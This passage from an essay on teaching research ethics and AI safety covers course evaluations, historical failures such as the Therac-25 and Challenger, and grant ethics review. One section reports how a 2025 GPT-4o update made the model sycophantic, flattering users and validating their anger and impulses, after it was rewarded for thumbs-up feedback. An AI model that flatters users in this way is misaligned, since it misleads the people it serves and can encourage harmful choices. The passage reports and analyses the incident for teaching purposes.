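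At follow-up, ten of the 17 respondents agreed that they had applied what they learnt, but only three reported taking any action, and one of those had talked to colleagues. Several said they had had no opportunity, and one had tried but had a supervisor who did not share the concern. Critics of ethics courses describe this problem, and it appeared even among volunteers, most of whom worked in a health department where people are already wary of corporate funding.

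### Volunteers and conscripts

The European team found that students on compulsory courses gained less knowledge than those on voluntary ones. Compulsion made no detectable difference to their judgment. Simple averages suggested that compulsory courses might do better at improving attitudes, sensitivity to ethical problems and behaviour, but the team had too few suitable studies to test this properly. The 2009 meta-analysis found no advantage for compulsory courses.

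The result for knowledge does not show that compulsion stops people learning, because volunteers may be more motivated, as the European team itself suggests. Consider a hypothetical department with 100 doctoral students, 30 of them keen. A safety course would raise the keen students' test scores by 12 points and the others' by 6. If the course is voluntary, only the keen students come, and the average gain is 12. If it is compulsory, everyone comes and the average gain drops to 7.8. The compulsory course looks worse, although each student learns as much from it as they would from the voluntary one, and the total gain across the department is more than twice as large.

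Compulsion might also make the teaching worse, for instance because classes are bigger or reluctant students spoil the discussions. In this example, even if compulsion halved what every student learned, the department would still gain slightly more in total than from the voluntary course, but it would pay for 100 places instead of 30. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the reluctant students are the ones likely to do damage, which none of these studies examined.

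A randomised trial in Botswana shows how misleading participants' motivation can be. Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues (2013), in *Building research capacity in Botswana*, enrolled 71 people, mostly university staff, health researchers and current or future members of ethics committees. All attended a two-day seminar and had online modules to complete. The researchers randomly chose 35 to receive an extra case by email every week for six weeks, with individual feedback on their answers. Three months later, everyone who came back took a test.

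Receiving the cases made no difference to the scores. But recipients who completed all six cases answered about three more of the 40 questions correctly than everyone else, after allowing for earlier scores. Barchi and colleagues conclude that completing the cases improved people's results. A simpler explanation is that people who finish six optional assignments are more diligent and would have done better anyway. Only 41 of the 71 participants came back for the test, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. Still, evaluating only those who finished the cases would have made the training look successful.

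Studies of voluntary courses routinely have this problem, because they test only people who chose to come and stayed to the end. A fair test of compulsion would randomly assign departments either to require a course or to make it optional, then test everyone, including those who never attended. None of the studies described here did that.

### Auckland's compulsory course

Since 2015, the University of Auckland has required every new student to complete an online course on academic integrity to receive a degree. The course has five modules and takes one or two hours. Students must score 100% on all five tests but can try as often as they like. The requirement created a natural experiment, in which a change outside the researchers' control produces groups they can compare. *Can Online Academic Integrity Instruction Affect University Students' Perceptions* (Stephens, Watson and colleagues,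 2021) compared a survey of 780 students in 2012, before the course existed, with a survey of 608 students who had completed it by 2017.

Admissions fell for three of the eight kinds of cheating in the later survey. The share of students who admitted to copying another student's work fell from 34% to 26%, to plagiarising from printed sources from 40% to 34%, and to using forbidden notes in a test from 8.5% to 5.6%. The share who admitted to plagiarising from the internet stayed at about 47%. In both years, almost four in five students admitted to at least one kind of cheating.

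The later students also thought that their fellow students understood and supported the university's policies less and cheated more often. Perhaps the course had made them more aware of cheating. Changes over the five years between the surveys could also explain some of the results. Plagiarism from printed books and journals fell but plagiarism from the internet did not, as one would expect if students had simply stopped using printed sources. Students who had taken the course in the previous three months also answered much like those who had taken it two or more years earlier, which makes it harder to credit the course.

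Because Auckland had no voluntary version, the study compares a compulsory course with no course. It suggests that a short online requirement has small effects at best. Stephens and colleagues contrast it with two earlier studies in which students had to complete a plagiarism tutorial as part of an ordinary course. Plagiarism fell by an estimated 41% in one and 75% in the other. Those students had to apply the lesson within weeks, to an assignment in the same course, whereas Auckland's had to remember it for years and apply it in every subject.

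The comparison suggests that where ethics training is placed may matter more than whether it is compulsory. It also gives some support to teaching ethics inside technical courses, since the tutorials that worked were compulsory, short and tied to the next piece of work.

### How universities responded to the mandates

NSF requires RCR training but leaves its content to each university. In *America COMPETES at 5 Years*, Phillips, Nestor and colleagues (2018) examined 108 research-intensive American universities' plans for meeting this requirement. Only 18% required some face-to-face teaching for everyone covered. Almost none varied the content by discipline, and some gave undergraduates only handouts. Phillips and colleagues concluded that the requirement had not produced a meaningful education for most of the people it was meant to reach.

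These were written plans, and some departments surely taught more than their university's plan required. But the study suggests another reason compulsory courses might teach less. Universities that offer a course because they must will often choose the cheapest one that satisfies the rule, and evaluators may then blame compulsion for the faults of a cheap course. The European team adjusted for some differences in teaching methods but could not adjust for the quality of the teachers.

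Oklahoma's course shows that a university can train all of its funded doctoral students and still report large gains. Its instructors are evaluated regularly, and the university retrains or dismisses those whose students do not improve. Few universities would take these steps for a course they offered only to pass an audit.

Students do not always resent compulsory ethics courses. *Ten tips for teaching research integrity to early career students*, which draws on twenty years of teaching, recommends making these courses compulsory. It quotes one student who found the course "surprisingly more interesting and stimulating than my expectations of a mandatory course", and another who wanted it to be compulsory for undergraduates too. The teachers picked these comments, so they are weak evidence of what the average student thinks. But they show that some students who expected to be bored were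 glad they attended, and a voluntary course might never have reached them.

### From research integrity to AI safety

Research-integrity courses mostly teach people to follow rules they may be tempted to break. Someone who drops inconvenient data usually knows it is wrong and has something to gain. Many AI failures, however, are honest mistakes. A researcher who leaves a password in published code gains nothing by it, and the designers who used the cost of care to measure illness gained nothing by that choice. People who make such mistakes would often act differently if they knew better, so training's large effects on knowledge may be more useful in AI safety than they have been in research integrity.

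That argument does not apply to the engineer who finds a fault the week before a launch. She already knows about the problem and needs the judgment and confidence to raise it. The smaller effects on judgment and the experience of the Bath participant with the unconcerned supervisor are better guides to her situation. The European team's results suggest that she would benefit more from rehearsing how to raise the fault than from another lecture on principles.

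Research integrity also has settled answers to many of its questions, such as who deserves authorship, and a course can teach them. AI safety has fewer settled answers, so teachers would have to spend more time on methods, such as how to look for failures that nobody has listed. Finding out why a model fails on some patients is a technical skill, closer to debugging a program than to choosing the most ethical response to a scenario. None of the meta-analyses measured a skill like this, so neither 0.78 nor 0.25 is an estimate of what a safety course would achieve.

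Requiring training may also be harder in AI safety. Almost any scientist can follow a course on authorship, but neuroscientists who know no machine learning would struggle with one on deceptive models, even if they were motivated.

Safety training is easier to evaluate than integrity training because an examiner can plant faults for students to find. A department that requires a safety course could randomly assign half of its new doctoral students to take it in the autumn and the other half in the spring. Testing everyone in January, before the second group starts, would show how much the course had taught students, including the reluctant ones. The department could also leave a fault in a model that students were using for another purpose and see who reported it without being asked.

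## Past technology failures as teaching material

Real failures are harder to learn from than faults a lecturer plants in a model, because people may argue for decades about what anyone could have known. With a planted fault, everyone can agree afterwards on what was wrong and whether a careful student could have found it. But real failures show students how competent engineers come to hurt people, and companies do repeat them. In 2015, Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, and in 2021 Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) attributes such repeats largely to developers' ignorance of earlier incidents.

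The NeuroAI students hoped to learn foresight from past technology failures, which works only if someone could have foreseen those failures. A failure was foreseeable if someone gave a specific warning beforehand, the warning reached someone who could act on it, and a workable remedy was available at the time. A warning is specific if it describes what is likely to go wrong. "This technology could be dangerous" does not count, because somebody says that about nearly every technology.

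The result of this test affects what a course should teach. If nobody gave a specific warning, students need practice in looking for hazards. If somebody did and nobody acted on it, they need to learn how to report a problem and how to respond to a report. A case can pass the test without anyone having behaved badly, since a manager can have sensible reasons for rejecting a warning that turns out to be right.

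### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and government documents.

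The Therac-25 needed a beam about a hundred times stronger for making X-rays than for electron treatment. A turntable moved the equipment for each kind of treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in place, the patient could receive a huge overdose. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware to prevent this, but the company left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out any programming errors that testing had missed.

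On 3 June 1985, a patient being treated with a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me." The hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could have fired an electron beam without spreading it out, and its engineers said it could not. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. A second overdose followed that July in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL suspected a faulty switch that sensed the position of the machine's turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It changed the design and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

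That September, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL for the same thing in November. The bureau also wanted the machine to end a treatment after certain dose errors. At the time, operators could continue after these errors by pressing a single key. The clinic's lawyer repeated the request for an independent check in January 1986. AECL cut the number of times an operator could press the key from five to three, but did not install an independent check at that stage.

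Two patients at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, then received fatal overdoses. On 21 March, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, quickly corrected it to "e" for electron and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. She pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. AECL told the hospital that it knew of no other overdoses, though Leveson and Turner point out that it certainly knew about the one in Hamilton. Engineers found nothing wrong, the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the second patient received his overdose four days later.

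Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They discovered that the fault appeared only if she made the correction quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the correction had to be made quickly.

The Marietta overdose was probably not foreseeable. AECL had found a problem with the same editing key a few months earlier, but nobody knows whether it was related. The Tyler deaths were foreseeable, because by then three parties had told AECL not to rely on the computer alone. However, the remedy they proposed might not have been enough to prevent the deaths. At Tyler, the turntable moved correctly to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings, so a check on the turntable alone could have missed the fault. Ending the treatment at the first error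 would probably have spared the first Tyler patient his second exposure.

AECL had a better remedy in its older Therac-20, which contained the same software error but had independent circuits that stopped the beam. At the University of Chicago, typing mistakes by students training on a Therac-20 only blew fuses.

The warnings failed partly because AECL treated each report as an isolated case and took its failure to reproduce a fault as evidence that none existed. It had no system for following up suspected accidents. Hospitals could not easily correct the company's mistakes, because American law did not require them to report such accidents until 1990 and staff at one hospital trusted the manufacturer's figure of five orders of magnitude.

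A researcher can copy Hager by asking the person who saw a fault to repeat exactly what they did, at the same speed. The other lesson is to keep at least one safeguard that does not depend on the software it guards against. Fixing individual bugs is a poor substitute because, as Leveson and Turner write, "there will always be another bug". In *The Therac-25*, a reflection thirty years later, Leveson observes that software now often controls the hardware backups too.

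### The abandoned retinal implants

Second Sight, a Californian company, sold an implant called the Argus II that gave some blind people crude vision. A camera on sunglasses sent video to a processor, which reduced it to 60 pixels and transmitted the pattern to electrodes in the eye. More than 350 people received the implant.

In July 2019, Second Sight wrote to users that it would stop making its eye implant but would support it for years to come, according to Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022). In a statement about the end of production, published by NS Medical Devices, its managers said they planned to add more than 25 jobs that year to work on a brain implant. By March 2020, the company had run out of money. Its staff fell from over 120 to 12 by May, its acting chief executive told the Foundation Fighting Blindness (2022).

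The company publicly announced that it was winding down, blaming the pandemic and a lack of finance (Optometry Today, *Second Sight Medical Products announces intention to wind down*, April 2020), but it did not write to its users. One user, Ross Doerr, heard about the lay-offs when he rang his therapist at the company, who had just lost her job. He later needed an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour and could not find out whether the scan was safe with his implant.

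*How an investigation gave voice to people* (Strickland and Harris, 2022), an account by the two journalists who uncovered most of this, describes no specific warning before the collapse that users would lose their support. Second Sight disclosed its money troubles in filings with the financial regulator, but a general risk of bankruptcy is not a specific warning about patients. It is also unclear whether a remedy was available. The company could have set aside money from each sale for spare parts and a helpline, but it was struggling to make a profit, and nobody could repair an implant once it was in the eye. On this evidence, the loss of support does not pass the test.

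The failure to tell patients is different, because telling them required no foresight. In March 2020, managers knew they were dismissing the people who answered patients' questions, and a letter would have cost little. They later wrote to American users and doctors about spare parts, after the reporters had started contacting customers.

The lesson for implant researchers is to decide before the first operation who will answer a radiologist's questions if the company closes. For example, hospitals could keep their own copies of the safety instructions. Doerr told Science Friday that disabled people learn from experience that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise". A design team that had consulted people like him early on might have heard this warning, which seems to have been missing.

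### An over-flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that there was a problem with the model's behaviour, and started to restore the previous version on Monday.

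OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a new version of its model came to flatter users. Developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests before launch measured it.

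Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the good metrics, launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

The testers' doubts reached people who could act, and the company could have fixed the problem by keeping the old version. But the case narrowly fails the test because the testers reported a feeling that something was off rather than a specific warning. It would have passed if a tester had written, for instance, that the model praised a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine and would probably do the same for thousands of users.

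Researchers can therefore learn to express unease as a specific example of what bothers them and a prediction of what could go wrong. A team can also decide before testing how much unease would delay a launch, because that is hard to judge fairly once the test results look good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when it cannot measure them precisely. All of this relies on OpenAI's own account, and the testers may remember their warnings as stronger than the company does.

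### Two accounts of the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal.

The Challenger launch passes every part of the test. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had classified the O-rings in the booster joints since December 1982 as a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The Online Ethics Center has reproduced memos about the joints by engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters. Roger Boisjoly wrote to the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, on 31 July 1985 about erosion of the O-rings. Arnie Thompson recommended extra shims and thicker O-rings as a quick way to reduce the risk, because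 some better solutions would take years. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day.

Engineering students usually hear the Challenger disaster told as a story of brave engineers and bad managers. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA's managers attacked the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, had supported his engineers, but he gave in after a senior colleague told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The commission that investigated the disaster also reported broken rules and pressure to keep to the schedule. In this account, managers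 knowingly risked other people's lives.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, began studying the Challenger launch because she wanted an example of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she recalls abandoning her hypothesis in the thirteenth month, when she found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. After working through the archives, she concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. Engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights, made repairs and watched the shuttle return safely each time. They gradually came to accept a risk that would once have alarmed them, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

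In *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, Lynch and Kline (2000) use Diane Vaughan's findings on the Challenger disaster to criticise ethics courses. They argue that these courses teach students to expect an obvious villain, when the real danger is a series of small, reasonable decisions. Courses often quote the manager who told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lynch and Kline say this remark misleads students, because the managers in the discussion were also engineers and had technical reasons for their view. The second-worst leak of hot gas had happened on the warmest flight, at 75°F, so the link with cold looked doubtful. The managers also believed that a second O-ring would hold if the main one failed. And the engineers had themselves certified the joints as an acceptable risk on earlier flights, which made their change of mind less persuasive.

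Vaughan's account fits the records better on whether managers broke the rules, but a decision can follow the rules and still be a bad one. The managers believed there was a backup, which contradicted NASA's classification of the O-rings. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the centre that managed the boosters, also cites the commission's conclusion that managers there and at Thiokol had failed to tell senior shuttle officials about the danger. Students could reasonably conclude that nobody meant to gamble with lives but that several people should have done better.

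Courses usually use past technology failures to teach courage and how to resist a manager. That is useful when somebody really is hiding a danger, which Lynch and Kline accept does happen, but it offers little to an engineer who has not noticed the danger.

Vaughan's version suggests teaching people to record exceptions. Suppose the team with the speech decoder decides to tolerate one unintended word in a thousand, and later tests a version that produces one in five hundred. A new team member could see the drift from a written record of the original limit and the reason for each departure from it.

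Lynch and Kline would change the exercises. In a typical one, a boss who distrusts the test data orders an engineer to work backwards from the result the boss wants, and students choose the engineer's response from a list. Most choose "other" and invent something more practical, such as running the tests again. Lynch and Kline approve of this, and would tell students more about the workplace's history and habits so that they have more to draw on. They would also have students play the boss.

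Organisations find these lessons hard to absorb. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book on Challenger was published, a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia and NASA lost the shuttle. Investigators reached conclusions similar to Vaughan's. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again."

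### Hindsight and the projects that went well

People who know how an event turned out tend to judge it as more predictable and find the earlier warnings more impressive, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not learn the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among people who were not told the result. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the result did not remove the effect.

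Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also had students predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A tester who had a vague doubt about a chatbot could likewise remember it as a stronger doubt after the chatbot failed. Hindsight could also affect students of the Challenger launch, who, as Lynch and Kline complain, find it easy to assume that they would have stopped it.

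Collections of disasters also mislead by leaving out the projects that went well. If five of 100 projects fail, and somebody gives a warning before 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes, then only four of the 23 projects with warnings fail.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Succeed | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

While these projects are under way, a manager faces warnings about 23 of them. Only four of the 23 (about 17%) will fail, so most of the people who give warnings will be wrong. A student who reads only about the five failures sees that somebody gave a warning in four of them, but doesn't see the 19 projects that had warnings and didn't fail, and may conclude that organisations ignore obvious dangers.

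The warnings are still valuable, because a project with a warning is about thirteen times as likely to fail as one without (17% against 1.3%). If a delay always prevents the failure, delaying all 23 projects with warnings is worthwhile when a failure does more than about six times as much harm as a delay. A radiation machine that can kill patients clearly meets that condition, and a chatbot update that can wait a week may meet it too.

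More specific warnings would help further. Suppose specific warnings come before 60% of the failures but only 2% of the successes. Then three of the roughly five projects with such a warning fail. This is a good reason to teach researchers to give an example and a prediction when they object, even if they cannot always do so.

Shuttle launches had a similar problem with warnings. Hans Mark, who left his post as a deputy director of NASA six months before the accident, took part in twelve launch decisions. Lynch and Kline report that each time, some engineers opposed the launch for fear of catastrophic failure. NASA delayed some of these launches and went ahead with others. Managers who had seen shuttles return safely despite such objections had some reason to doubt the next one, though luck may have played a part in those returns.

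Looking only at failures also hid evidence that might have prevented the Challenger accident. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no clear pattern when it plotted only the flights with damaged O-rings against temperature. Adding the flights without damage showed that all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

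The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, is a good source of older cases. One is asbestos, whose dangers the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898, about a century before Britain banned it completely. In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and judged that only four had led to unnecessary regulation. One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which more than 40 million people were vaccinated against an epidemic that did not occur.

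That finding is a useful reply to people who dismiss warnings as scaremongering. It does not show that warnings are nearly always right, because Hansen and Tickner did not study a representative sample. Many unfounded warnings never lead to regulation or appear in histories.

### The AI Incident Database in class

The AI Incident Database, modelled on a database of aviation accidents, is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. It listed more than 400 incidents by 2023, when Feffer and colleagues tried it out in the first class of a graduate elective on AI and society at an American research university. Most of the students knew a good deal about machine learning, but 73% had no training in AI ethics.

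The session lasted 80 minutes. Each student looked through ten incidents, chose one, and noted who was responsible, who suffered and how it ended. Teams of four then searched for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. The students also completed questionnaires before and after the class.

Two-thirds of the students said the exercise had made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it had made them less motivated. More students than before chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value in AI, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Before the class, none had named safety as a topic they wanted to study. Several were struck by how few of the incidents had been properly resolved.

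Only 30 students completed both questionnaires, and there was no control group. Two of the three researchers also taught the course, so some students may have answered to please them. The second questionnaire followed within three days and measured opinions, so it could not show whether students had become better at spotting hazards. Most still believed that experts should prevent harm, but the database had not given them a clearer idea of how to do so.

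Feffer and colleagues suspect that students' priorities shifted because the database contains so many car accidents and similar failures. If so, a database full of privacy breaches might have pushed them towards privacy. Any collection of incidents has this weakness, because its contents depend on what journalists cover and volunteers submit, and it includes no count of the systems that worked. Students cannot tell from such a collection whether self-driving cars are more dangerous than hiring software or human drivers.

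The questions also covered what happened and who was to blame, but not what anyone had known beforehand, so the exercise could make students more aware of harm without giving them much practice at foresight. A question about prior knowledge would be easy to add, although news reports often do not contain the answer. Engineering courses have used famous disasters for decades, but as Feffer and colleagues note, there is still little empirical work on what students get from studying them.

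### A better exercise

A stronger exercise would give students only what people knew before the outcome. The teacher could prepare files on six projects, some that failed and some that went well, using documents from before the launch and changing the names. Each file would include a warning. For each project, students would estimate the chance of a serious failure, decide whether to launch, delay or run another test, and write down what evidence would change their minds. The teacher would tell them what happened after they had finished.

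Business schools have used a disguised version of the Challenger launch decision for many years. In Carter Racing, by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin, students must decide whether to enter a car in a race although its engine gasket has failed several times. The figures they first receive cover only the races in which it failed. Many groups choose to race, and then learn that the data came from the space shuttle's O-rings. Students learn to ask for data on the races without failures, but because every class faces the same disaster, they cannot learn from the exercise that people who give warnings are often wrong.

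The teacher can measure hindsight bias by secretly telling half the class how each project ended, then asking the whole class to estimate the chance of failure, with the informed half answering as if they did not know. If the informed half's estimates are closer to the actual outcome than the other half's, the students have reproduced Fischhoff's result themselves, which may convince them more than a lecture would.

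Scoring should reward good estimates, not lucky decisions. One method is to square the difference between a student's estimate and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, so that lower scores are better. A student who gives a project a 20% chance of failing scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. With only six projects, luck affects the scores a lot, so they are better suited to discussion than to grading. The teacher should also explain how the files were chosen. Otherwise, if three of the six projects fail, students might conclude that half of all warnings are right.

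Projects that went well after drawing warnings are harder to find than disasters. One candidate is GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 because it feared misuse. The company released the model in stages and published the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Students could debate whether the warning was wrong or the delay helped. The distinction matters because a warning is not a false alarm if acting on it helped the project go well.

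Research groups could build better material from their own work. A lab could record each safety objection when someone raises it, along with what the lab decided and what happened afterwards. After a few years, new doctoral students could practise judging objections from projects similar to their own, including some that turned out to be right and some that did not.

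## Ethics review and safety criteria in research grants

Keeping a record of safety objections is voluntary, and the labs least interested in safety are the least likely to start one. But most university labs need grants, so funders can reach researchers who would never sign up for an ethics or safety course.

A funder can make ethics review a condition of funding, score ethics or safety alongside scientific merit when choosing which applications to fund, or set aside a budget for safety research. These options give applicants different incentives.

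An ethics condition on a grant applies to every applicant, but it gives them no reason to do more than pass. If the funder checks ethics after choosing the winners, an applicant can disclose a serious risk without losing the grant to a rival who kept quiet.

A scored criterion, which is closest to what the NeuroAI students wanted, rewards people for doing more than the minimum. Suppose a funder scores merit and safety out of five and weights them at 90% and 10%. A proposal with 4.5 for merit and 2 for safety gets 4.25, while one with 4.3 for merit and 5 for safety gets 4.37. Even a small weight can therefore decide between proposals near the funding line, where most scores are close.

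However, a safety score also rewards applicants for making their projects look safe. An applicant who describes every danger in a project may score lower than one who mentions a single small risk and solves it. Conix, De Block and Vaesen (2021), in *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices*, argue that competition for grants already pushes researchers to violate values in their own codes of conduct. A safety score would give applicants a reason to exaggerate the safety of their projects as well.

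A dedicated budget for safety research changes what people choose to study. It can support a postdoc who wants to spend three years studying how speech decoders fail. But it doesn't affect the conduct of researchers who never apply for it, and it gives others a reason to relabel their existing work as safety research.

### Why ordinary ethics boards miss harm to society

Yuan and colleagues complained that review boards often lack the expertise to judge AI projects. Recruiting better-qualified members would not be enough in the United States, because boards there are not supposed to consider harm to society. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, directs them to ignore "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Many boards also decline to review projects that study an algorithm rather than people.

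An ethics board reviewing a study of a speech decoder would ask whether the volunteers had given informed consent, but it would have to disregard whether the police might one day use the device in interrogations.

Researchers get used to thinking about risk in one way. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the bioethicist David Magnus describes a team developing wearable robots. The team had thought carefully about every danger to its study participants, but not about the privacy problems that could arise once people wore the robots in everyday life.

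Stanford's Ethics and Society Review tries to address the risks that research poses to society. It began when the philosopher Debra Satz remarked, in an email about a rejected grant application, that ethics boards dealt with risks to human subjects and not to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, and the political scientist Margaret Levi took the idea to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university. HAI's leaders put them in touch with Magnus, who had long experience of ethics review, and agreed to withhold grants until researchers had completed the new process.

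### From the statement to the money

Applicants attach a statement of about a page to their proposal. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* suggests three parts for each risk: what could go wrong after the research leaves the lab, a principle that researchers in the field should follow to reduce the risk, and what the team will do about it in its design. A team developing a sensor might write that employers could use it to watch their staff, that the people being sensed should control the data, and that the sensor's algorithm will therefore run on the user's device.

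The organisers insisted on the last two parts because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, according to *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021).

HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals first and sends only those it wants to fund to the ethics panel. At least two panellists read each proposal, including one who knows the broad field and one with a different perspective. Members of the first panel came from departments including computer science, medicine, history and anthropology. Each panellist writes comments and rates their concern from one to five, but applicants don't see the score. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which teams must reply.

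The first comments are anonymous and the chairs handle later correspondence, so that panellists do not have to argue with their own colleagues. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The panel then makes its recommendation and HAI releases the money. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leaders decide, so the panel can delay a grant or advise against it but cannot block it.

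In one of the larger projects, six academics wanted to build AI tutors and test them in schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers and whose data the team would collect. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those who were easy to engage and neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, to test them on different groups of students and to work with experts on educational equity. Someone could later check whether the team had kept the first two promises.

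Another team planned to detect stress at work. It acknowledged that oppressive employers might misuse the technology, but said only that it would take privacy seriously. The panel sent the proposal back. After meeting with one of the chairs, the researchers explained how they would protect their data, but still did not say what should happen once a company sold the product. They eventually promised to describe the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel thought this was enough for the level of risk. This promise is much weaker than the tutor team's, because an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore what the papers say about privacy.

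### The first year's results

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent back 16 of them (39%), made up of all six large proposals and ten of the 35 smaller "seed" proposals. Three of the seed-grant teams went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received 26 replies, covering 23 of the 35 projects. All the respondents were willing to go through the process again (95% confidence interval 87–100%), although about eight would do so only if a funder required it. Fifty-eight per cent said the process had influenced the design of their project, though the confidence interval was wide (37–77%).

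Four of the six researchers whose proposals were returned reported an influence, compared with 11 of the 20 others. The numbers are too small for the difference to mean much, but the similar rates suggest that writing the statement may matter as much as arguing with the panel. One engineer said the team had spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use its technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the reviewers.

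Interviews produced a lower figure than the survey. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name something specific they had changed, and two of those changes were significant. One team studying well-being in buildings was considering making privacy its main research question. Six other researchers, whose projects had barely started, expected the review to affect their later decisions.

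These findings all come from researchers' own reports. The study had no control group and no measure of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had chosen this grant programme because it included the review. Every surveyed project had also been selected for funding by HAI and approved by the panel, so the survey left out rejected applicants, who might have been more critical. A better test would randomly exempt some projects from the review and have outside experts compare the research designs without knowing which projects had been reviewed.

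The panel's comments are firmer evidence that researchers miss risks. On 26 of the 35 seed grants, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. Some panellists may have felt obliged to find something, but the applicants also had trouble understanding what the review was for. It was meant to look beyond matters for an ordinary ethics board, such as participants' consent, yet 14 of the 35 statements discussed them.

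The statements also covered ethics far more than safety. Eighteen discussed whether the data or the participants were representative, but only two discussed what would happen if the tool malfunctioned or someone used it wrongly. Panellists raised these risks in four projects. A researcher could therefore have completed the process without thinking much about how the system might fail.

### Changes since 2020 and the cost of review

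By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) described the experience in a submission to NSF, which wanted advice on adding similar questions to its own grants.

The biggest change was to the form. Several of the first applicants wanted more guidance, and one complained that the original prompt amounted to "what do you think is wrong?" The newer form has specific questions, such as whose interests the project leaves out and what could happen if the tool malfunctions after release. The organisers also give applicants a list of common risks with sample solutions.

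Safety now comes up more often. The submission reports errors in the AI tool as a risk in 34% of HAI projects and user mistakes in 23%. Bias is still the most common risk, at 80%, followed by deliberate misuse at 61%. The organisers changed their categories over the years, and AI changed too, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the new categories.

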